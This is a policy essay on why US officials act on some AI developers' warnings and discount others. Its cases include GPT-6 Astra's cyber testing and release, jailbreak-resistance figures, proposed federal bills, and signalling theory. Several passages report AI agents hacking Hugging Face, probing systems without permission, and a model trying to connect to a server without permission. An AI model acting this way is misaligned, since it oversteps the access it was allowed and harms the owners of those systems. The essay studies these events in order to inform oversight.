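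British government testers later provided stronger support. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security design that specialists had reviewed. The testers had not planted a way in, so models had to find their own. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

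These results fit OpenAI's description of a large jump in ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. But the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a criminal with an ordinary account could do. They also appeared three months after Astra's release, too late to inform the public debate about whether to release it.

### A release with limits

On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to business users in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defence, and planned a version with added cyber guardrails for paying ChatGPT subscribers. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that both versions blocked the most advanced hacking functions, which a small group of testers would get first. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a tier for people doing authorised defensive work.

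The system card reports that Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. These exploits demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw, and defenders need them to decide which flaws to fix first. A criminal who took over a defender's account could want them too, and OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security.

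OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. In the company's tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests that used a jailbreak to seek forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and says it took steps against them.

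OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The monitoring could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. On 5 November the company launched a version of Astra for vulnerability research, as Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

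OpenAI's leaders made the final decision that the safeguards were good enough for release, on the advice of an internal safety group.

### The government's silent review

The Trump administration reviewed Astra under the voluntary process set up by the June executive order. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman said of taking part, "we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials had not told the company it needed to change anything.

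The Next Web calls this a weaker reassurance than it sounds, because OpenAI did not need officials' permission. Officials also did not have to disclose anything about the review, and the White House did not respond to repeated requests from CBS News for comment on its framework. The public therefore knows the outcome only from OpenAI, the company under review.

Officials had been more demanding in June, when the framework was still unfinished. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" during that review, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. Sometimes OpenAI fixed a problem that testers had found, and sometimes it persuaded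 them that the model's behaviour was desirable.

Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 and had a higher danger rating, yet it drew no public request for limits. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already restricted the most dangerous functions before the launch. The reviewers may also have been satisfied with the safeguards, or may have examined them less thoroughly than in June. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

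### Trump's guardrails, the accord and the Clayton task force

On 14 September, Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies, posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He had also called the issue a "hoax". He was reacting to a series of industry warnings, including claims that AI could wipe out humanity, and did not mention Astra's rating.

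In the same post he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June export order partly supports this claim, though the order's legal basis is disputed.

The day after Trump's post, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

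The accord resembles the commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, which also carried no penalty. The main addition is the auditor, who can check whether a company follows its own controls. Those controls are aimed at models that act unexpectedly, so they would do little about a customer who deliberately asks a model for an exploit.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). This expanded the intelligence agencies' role in AI policy, which had already grown in June, when an order put the NSA director in charge of deciding which models count as covered.

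In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton urging a national strategy for AI safety and cyber defence. They wrote again on 18 November, warning that AI was making it easier to find and exploit software flaws and that "our defences are not keeping pace". They asked the task force, which is not obliged to comply, for faster deployment of defensive AI tools, strong security standards for AI agents, and immediate protection for critical infrastructure, banks and widely used software.

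### Three proposals for federal law

By November, Congress had many AI bills before it. Three proposals would give the federal government some power to stop a dangerous model, but they differ in who would examine the model and how much proof officials would need.

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | In the House since June; a sponsor is rewriting it | In the House since 10 November | Private draft, not introduced |
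| What triggers action | An "imminent catastrophic risk" for an emergency order; other duties apply routinely | First release, or a substantial change, of any covered model | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Who examines the model | Independent auditors | The NSA | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who can stop it | The Commerce Secretary | The government, for up to 60 days; after that, release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

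The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require AI developers to report incidents and assess their models' safety. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan argued that the bill would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security agencies.

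The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which has lost it support among some safety advocates and Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

The American AI Security Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the NSA review models for serious cyber threats and for the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This would protect companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because the NSA lacked the staff to finish its review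 in time. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

Anthropic's draft bill grew out of a policy framework the company published in June. Under that framework, the rules would apply only to companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, the only federal agency that could suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

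Anthropic has an interest in requiring a judge's approval, since it lost two products in June to a letter from the Commerce Department. The requirement would also protect its competitors and force officials to explain their evidence to someone outside the administration. But a judge with no technical staff might struggle to decide quickly whether a jailbreak could lead to a billion dollars of damage.

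The three proposals would have affected Astra very differently. Under the American AI Security Act, OpenAI would have had to give Astra, as a covered model, to the NSA before release, whatever rating the company had chosen. If the NSA had received it on 7 August, the first 30 days would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual release, and an extension would have run until 6 October. Under the other two proposals, a Critical rating alone would probably not have stopped the model. Officials would have needed evidence that a catastrophe was close despite the safeguards, and OpenAI would have cited its restrictions as evidence that none was.

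The American AI Security Act would also require a review of biological capabilities, while the June order covers only cyber capabilities. OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical in biology, and the model scored below every provisional threshold the company used for that level. But a version without the usual refusals, tested by SecureBio, produced the first answer to earn full marks on both criteria of a test of evading DNA synthesis screening. SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the method would work in practice. NSA reviewers might have been able to investigate such a result before release if they had enough biologists.

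### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so the poll is weak evidence of demand for rules on hacking or biological weapons.

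The new majorities take over in January but can't pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters of compulsory reviews will therefore need support from Republicans such as Lawler.

Funding for cyber defence may come sooner than new rules for developers. On 12 November Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, $77 million more than the previous year, including over $60 million to hire for critical positions. Trump had proposed a large cut. The appropriators also set aside at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests of civilian agencies, which would help the agencies find flaws no matter who makes the next powerful model.

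### The rating or the summer's incidents?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, in the best-known incident of the summer. Other AI developers and agencies also reported agents entering or probing systems without permission. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack, but it issued its first warning about the model less than a month later.

In June, before the attack and the rating, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic published the framework behind its draft, so neither event could have prompted them. Both events could have influenced Gottheimer, who announced his bill on 18 September, 17 days after the rating.

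His stated reason comes closest to a response to a rating like Astra's. He said it was important to look at powerful models "before they're deployed", an argument that rests on what a model can do, whether or not it has already caused harm. But he also wants Congress to address rogue AI agents, and has proposed a separate Stop Rogue AI Act that would have NIST write standards for using AI agents securely.

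Other lawmakers focused more clearly on agents and incidents. Senator Josh Hawley promoted a bill to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Roll Call reports that he welcomed the administration's informal testing but wanted to "put a little more process around it". He and Senator Chris Murphy also proposed making developers and operators liable when their agents hack someone. In their November letter, Cantwell and Rounds cited rogue AI disrupting banking services and a Chinese model that tried to connect to a server without permission. They also cited flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. This last example is closer to the danger OpenAI described.

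In those statements, none of these lawmakers gave Astra's rating as a reason for acting. The rating may still have influenced them privately, or made the summer's incidents seem more alarming, but the public evidence that the rating changed policy is much weaker than the evidence that the incidents did. A new bipartisan House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, has more than two dozen members and also plans to investigate incidents in which AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would reportedly expand safety incident reporting.

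## Why officials act on some warnings and discount others

Federal officials briefed bankers the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but took 18 months to turn a presidential order on DNA screening into policy. The table compares the eight cases on five questions.

| Case | Who warned whom? | In what document? | Who checked the claim? | What did the government do, and how fast? | Was anyone bound? |
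|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological forecast, 2023 | Amodei, to a Senate subcommittee and, privately, US officials | Testimony and briefings | Only Anthropic and its chosen experts at the time | Biden's order, 97 days after the hearing, though work on it had already begun | Developers, until January 2025 |
| DNA screening, 2025–26 | Four AI chief executives and dozens of others, to Congress | Open letter, a year after a presidential order | Outside researchers tested models and novices | White House policy, 18 months after the order and five after the letter | Buyers with federal life-science funding, from October 2027 |
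| State and EU disclosure laws | Developers, to legislators | Published research and letters about bills | Mostly the developers | California's law, a year after the veto of a stricter bill; EU duties from August 2025 | Large developers |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic, to victims, unnamed authorities and then the public | Misuse report | Nobody who has said so publicly | House hearing, 34 days after publication | Nobody |
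| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, to senior officials and companies | Briefings and technical reports | UK AISI, within ten days | Bank briefing the same day; patching directive after 64 days | Civilian federal agencies |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Anthropic, to the White House (the Mythos warning again) | Briefings and technical reports | UK AISI and, by one official's account, US intelligence agencies | Order signed after 56 days | Federal agencies; developers may decline |
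| Export order, June 2026 | Amazon, to the Treasury secretary and others | Phone calls and a research report | Disputed | Export ban, three days after the models' release | Anthropic, for 18 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI, to the public and government agencies | Announcements and a system card | The company Irregular, then UK AISI | Voluntary review, with no changes requested, by OpenAI's account | Nobody |

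Officials sometimes acted before they had proof. Bessent and Powell met the bankers before UK AISI had published its tests, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 while the seriousness of the flaw was in dispute. OpenAI published stronger test results for Astra than Amazon had for Fable 5, yet the government placed no public limits on Astra. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach that summer "proactive but volatile".

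### A sender that gains from alarm

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark described how frightening he found the technology. Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, Pietsch reports.

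The charge could hold even if Anthropic never lied. A company could publish only its most alarming true results, frighten legislators into writing expensive rules, and then comply with them more easily than a start-up or a group that gives its models away. LeCun made a similar accusation a month later. Sacks repeated it in August 2026, after leaving the White House, and warned of "a DMV for AI", referring to the agencies that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

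The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the original attack "perplexing". Amodei replied a week after the attack in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), saying that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption in California's SB 53. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

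That answer is convincing for start-ups but less so for larger rivals such as Meta, which would have to comply. But OpenAI and Google both opposed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, which suggests that safety rules do not reliably enrich the leading developers. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite rules on food safety and labour. But restaurants are much cheaper to open than frontier AI companies, so a rule that drove out even one AI developer would do more damage to competition.

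Some people who distrust the developers want more rules. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that AI companies could not be trusted to set safety rules, and asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Sacks's charge is therefore a reason to check a developer's claims, but it doesn't settle whether they are true or what officials should do about them.

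### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that was too hard for her, she has no reason to exaggerate and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing when she says she is highly able.

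Neither an AI developer nor a government wants an epidemic, but the developer may want officials to think the danger is somewhat greater than it is. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's can credibly report only which of a few broad ranges the truth falls in. The ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

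Suppose, with invented numbers, that danger runs from 0 to 1, every level is equally likely, and the developer always wants officials to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Officials can't trust an exact number, because the developer would inflate it. They can trust a choice between two labels if "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means anything above. Officials then assume the middle of the range they hear, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose model is at 0.2 would like them to believe 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the developer does best by honestly choosing "low". If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, officials could learn nothing from its warnings.

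Scientific uncertainty is one reason a rating such as "cannot rule out" covers so wide a range. Another may be that officials can learn something from a coarse label even when they have reason to distrust a precise figure from the same company.

The theory assumes that officials know which way the developer leans, but in practice people disagree about this. Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company played it down in its prospectus. One company could do both, stressing danger when it asks for a law and safety when it is about to launch a product.

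### Which actions cost a developer something

A developer can make a warning more believable by backing it with something expensive. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to keep its word. It describes four kinds, and developers have done things that resemble each:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that is embarrassing or expensive to break. A safety framework is one, and since January 2026 a large developer that breaks its own framework also risks a fine in California.
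- **Sunk costs** are those a sender accepts from the start, such as the price of building facilities to test models.
- **Installment costs** fall due later. Anthropic's biological classifiers are a continuing expense of this kind.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners a period of free use of Mythos Preview, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they put in and $125 per million they got out, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

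The size of a developer's sacrifice matters less than whether a developer that did not believe its own warning would have made the same sacrifice. By that test, withholding Mythos was moderately strong evidence that Anthropic believed its warning. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, but it also got worldwide publicity and the attention of the largest banks. OpenAI's pause in some internal work on Astra was stronger evidence in one respect, because the company lost time in a race with its competitors.

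Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. That is good evidence of his concern about China, but not of whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a virus. The warnings in the share prospectus are also skewed toward overstatement, because securities law punishes companies much more for omitting risks than for exaggerating them.

Letting outsiders test the model is probably the most convincing step a developer can take, since a tester may report that the danger is smaller than the developer claimed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A developer moves towards verifiable disclosure when it gives a model to UK AISI, though it may still choose which version to hand over.

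### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, officials initially think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are not. The developer warns about 90 of the dangerous ones and 540 of the others. An official who hears a warning should therefore put the chance of danger at 90 out of 630:

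(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

If an independent test comes back positive for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, it will flag 72 dangerous models and 54 harmless ones among the 630 with warnings. For a model that tests positive, the chance of danger rises to 72 out of 126, or about 57%.

Most of the increase in the official's estimate comes from the test, which would have raised it from 10% to 47% even without a warning. A developer that warned falsely only 10% of the time could have raised it to 50% with a warning alone, which is why a reputation for restraint is valuable. Officials would learn more from silence by the developer that warns often than from its warnings, because the chance of danger would fall to under 3%.

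The calculation works only if the test and the warning don't share mistakes. If outside testers used the developer's questions, a flaw in those questions could produce both a false warning and a false confirmation.

Even a 14% chance can justify a response that takes little time or effort. Bessent and Powell gave up part of a day to brief the bankers, which would have been reasonable even if they doubted much of what Anthropic said. Withdrawing a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people requires a higher probability or a much greater possible harm. The speed of a response therefore doesn't show how firmly officials believed the warning.

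### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubted that Mythos was a new kind of threat. He pointed out that Anthropic had credited its previous model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities, and had now simply changed the number to "thousands". Mythos scored 83.1% on a public test, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Newport found Anthropic's other claims hard to judge because the company kept the model private. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained of "purposely vague language that obscures evidence", according to *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*.

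Newport's comparison is fair for finding flaws, where even later evidence of a jump was weak. But it leaves out exploiting those flaws, where the change was larger. UK AISI's tests soon gave outsiders some independent results.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, stay hidden or escape the police, according to *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei was warning about AI acting on its own, but officials could usefully apply the same standard to warnings about misuse. Anthropic explained the OpenBSD flaw in enough detail to meet that standard, but in 2023 it had withheld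 the steps with which its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A developer that has to keep such details secret can still show them to experts with security clearances, who can report whether they agree. Disaster research suggests that such confirmation matters. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) found that people usually look for confirmation of a warning before they act, and respond better to specific messages from several credible sources.

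Officials have sometimes accepted warnings with little confirmation. Members of Congress accepted Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign without published technical evidence, but security researchers did not. The lack of evidence therefore explains the researchers' reaction much better than it explains how officials in Washington responded.

### Mixed evidence

Early uplift experiments gave some support to the members of Congress who called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", and the later laboratory trial also did not find a clear benefit from using AI. A legislator can reasonably ask for better evidence before imposing costs on a whole industry.

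Governments that act early on limited evidence may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected, particularly if a model's abilities improve suddenly. The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from around the world under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this an "evidence dilemma" in its first edition in January 2025.

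Officials could reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger action. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain protections ready if a model reaches a certain capability, and must delay the model if they are not. Legislators could do the same by agreeing, for instance, that developers must give early notice to a health agency if novices with a model's help complete laboratory tasks twice as often as novices without it. The rule would apply only if a trial produced that result, so sceptics would not have to accept it before then, and supporters would have to accept that it might not take effect. However, someone must pay for the trial and repeat it for new models.

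Historians of intelligence give officials a reason not to wait for an unmistakable sign. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, showed that American officials had many accurate signals before the Japanese attack in 1941, but that these were mixed with many misleading ones and looked obvious only afterwards. Her finding supports collecting more evidence and preparing cheap defences, but not believing every alarm. It is easy to misuse, since anyone with a weak warning can compare it to Pearl Harbor.

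The 2026 appeal for DNA screening avoided the dilemma because screening would be useful no matter who turned out to be right about AI.

### GPT-2 and earlier false alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and other harmful material. It released larger versions in stages from May and the full model in November. The feared harms did not appear, which The Decoder attributes partly to similar models already being available by then. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, was OpenAI's policy director at the time.

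The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the same routine in 2026, writing in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release, then added some guardrails and sold it, and that it had "played the media like a fiddle". His criticism has force because a company has an obvious reason to declare an emergency that it can end by launching a product.

However, OpenAI was predicting what people might do with fake text, while Anthropic had evidence of working attacks on real software. The developer Simon Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified.

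OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was also not clearly a false alarm. OpenAI described a possible danger and took a precaution, and nobody can know what would have happened without that precaution. The engineer Chip Huyen made a better criticism in 2019, that the staged release achieved little because others could easily reproduce the model. A similar criticism applies to Mythos, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched one of its most striking results within weeks.

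False alarms do cause harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American districts and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between districts, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Military officials face the same problem. In spring 1973, when war seemed close, Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense, but no attack came. Its leaders were slower to mobilise before the real attack in October.

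Developers' warnings about biological attacks are harder to check than tornado forecasts because nobody can count the attacks that safeguards prevented. They could make their record easier to judge by stating in advance what they expect to happen and by when.

GPT-2 seems to have influenced commentators more than governments. Sacks, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, thought the Mythos warning was largely genuine. Walden (2026), in *Former national cyber director*, also took it seriously 16 days after the announcement. Both offered expert judgements rather than new test results.

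### Rivalry with China

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reports. Sacks has argued that an approval agency would create long queues and handicap American companies, since China would not adopt the same constraints.

Competition from China is a serious objection to rules that delay models. If Chinese developers released a comparable model during a 90-day review, a criminal could use the Chinese model, and American companies would have lost customers without preventing the misuse. This concern probably helped shorten the voluntary review to 30 days.

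Kahn replies that China also regulates AI, and that its laws on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than those of the United States. A better reply is that many responses don't slow developers. Screening DNA orders and patching government servers, for example, protect people from both American and Chinese models. Johnson was also arguing against a moratorium, whereas the main bills before Congress proposed reviews and emergency powers.

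Fear of China can also make officials more willing to act. It helped Anthropic's espionage report get officials' attention, and the export order was meant partly to keep American models away from foreign military intelligence.

### A warning from a political opponent

An official may suspect that a company close to the previous administration is using a warning to bring back that administration's policies. Anthropic hired several people who had worked on AI under Biden. According to *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, Semafor described these hires as one of the main triggers of the Trump White House's hostility. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that the company has also had to deny that its models are "woke". Amodei's 2025 statement listed the company's Republican advisers, its defence work and its praise for the president's AI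 plan.

The hostility later affected policy. On 5 June 2026, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House reports that some experts consider the directive a response to the Pentagon dispute.

Yet the same administration took Anthropic's warning about Mythos seriously and tried to get access to the model. In June, officials refused to accept Anthropic's reassurances about Fable 5. Political distrust may therefore lead officials to discount what a company says in its own favour more than its warnings. If so, distrust would make warnings more effective and harder to withdraw.

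### Too few people to respond

Some officials believe a warning but can do little about it. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, acknowledged this problem to lawmakers in 2026. The Institute for Progress has recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times its reported allocation.

Voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Biological defence has the same political weakness, because voters don't notice when it prevents an epidemic.

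More staff would help governments check warnings but would not guarantee a response. Britain has a much better-funded testing body than the United States, but its tests of Mythos did not lead to a frontier AI bill. Despite its shortages, CISA used its existing powers to issue the firmest American cyber directive.

### A developer that keeps building

Marcus also objects that Anthropic keeps building the technology it warns about. On this argument, its leaders would stop if they really feared a catastrophe, so officials should judge them by their conduct and discount their warnings.

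Developers can answer that a rival would soon build the same model with less care. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos quickly, which supports the claim that a rival would build it soon, but not that the rival would be less careful. Every company in a race can make this argument, including the careless ones, so it doesn't help officials identify the careful ones.

A developer's decision to keep building is also weaker evidence against its warning than it seems. The developer keeps all the revenue from a new model, while the harm from an epidemic would fall mostly on other people, so it might continue even if it sincerely believed that the danger to society outweighed the benefits. Its decision shows only that it expects to gain. Officials did not publicly reject a warning because the developer kept building in any of the eight cases.

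### Why cyber drew faster action than biology

Cyber warnings are easier to demonstrate than biological ones, since a tester can safely try out an exploit but not a pathogen. Demonstration could explain why officials responded differently to Mythos and to the espionage report, a cyber warning that had no published evidence and led only to a hearing. But it doesn't explain the response to Astra, whose demonstrated exploits led to no public restrictions.

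A second explanation is that cyber officials already had the authority they needed. The Treasury could call the banks, and CISA could order agencies to install patches. In biology, as Evans and colleagues argued, nobody was clearly in charge. But the White House left biology out of its June order even though CAISI already tested models for both biological and cyber dangers.

Officials could also use the cyber models to find and repair flaws, which gave them a reason to engage with Anthropic. DNA screening is a ready defence against biological misuse, but DNA sellers and buyers pay for it, and only Congress can require everyone to use it. The appeal of a powerful cyber tool may even have distorted priorities. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that efforts to control who gets advanced models may take money and attention away from upgrading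 the systems those models could be used to attack.

Visible incidents only partly explain why officials act on some warnings and discount others. Real intrusions in 2025 led to a hearing, but officials held a same-day meeting about Mythos before anyone was known to have misused it. The earlier attacks may still have made officials readier to believe the warning about Mythos, and the summer's incidents with AI agents clearly helped prompt Congress to act.

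The best single comparison comes from June 2026. Anthropic published its biological warning about Mythos 5 three days before the export order took the model offline, but public accounts of the government's reasons concern hacking and foreign access, and no agency is known to have acted on the biological finding. The developer, the administration and the week were the same in both cases, so political hostility and fear of China cannot easily explain the difference. One thing that did differ is that Amazon had telephoned the Treasury about the cyber flaw, while no one is known to have made a similar call about the biological finding.

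The gap in response times between cyber and biology also narrows when similar responses are compared. Officials can arrange a meeting with bankers faster than they can pass a screening law. Among binding measures, CISA's directive took 64 days and Biden's order, which covered biology, took 97. The framework for DNA screening followed six months later. Policy progress on biology slowed after 2025, even as the models improved, so a change of government may explain as much of the gap as the nature of the threat does.

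### What eight cases cannot decide

Three of the eight cases belong to a single chain of events, because the Mythos warning contributed to the June order and shaped the argument over the export ban. Anthropic took part in nearly all eight. An apparent pattern in how officials respond to cyber warnings could instead reflect the involvement of one company, or a few months in 2026 when officials were unusually alert.

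The cases also can't show which factor mattered most in the cyber response, because the Mythos case combined demonstrable flaws, a defensive use and officials with the right powers. Separating these explanations would require a cyber warning with good evidence but no available fix, or a biological warning that an agency could act on immediately.

The public also doesn't know exactly what Anthropic told officials in private briefings or what the officials asked. If those briefings changed officials' minds, the published documents may have mattered very little.

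All eight cases also involve some visible government response. Warnings that an official read and put aside leave few traces, and there may be many more of them. A fair estimate of how often governments discount warnings would need a list of every warning developers sent, including private ones, with the date someone in government received it.
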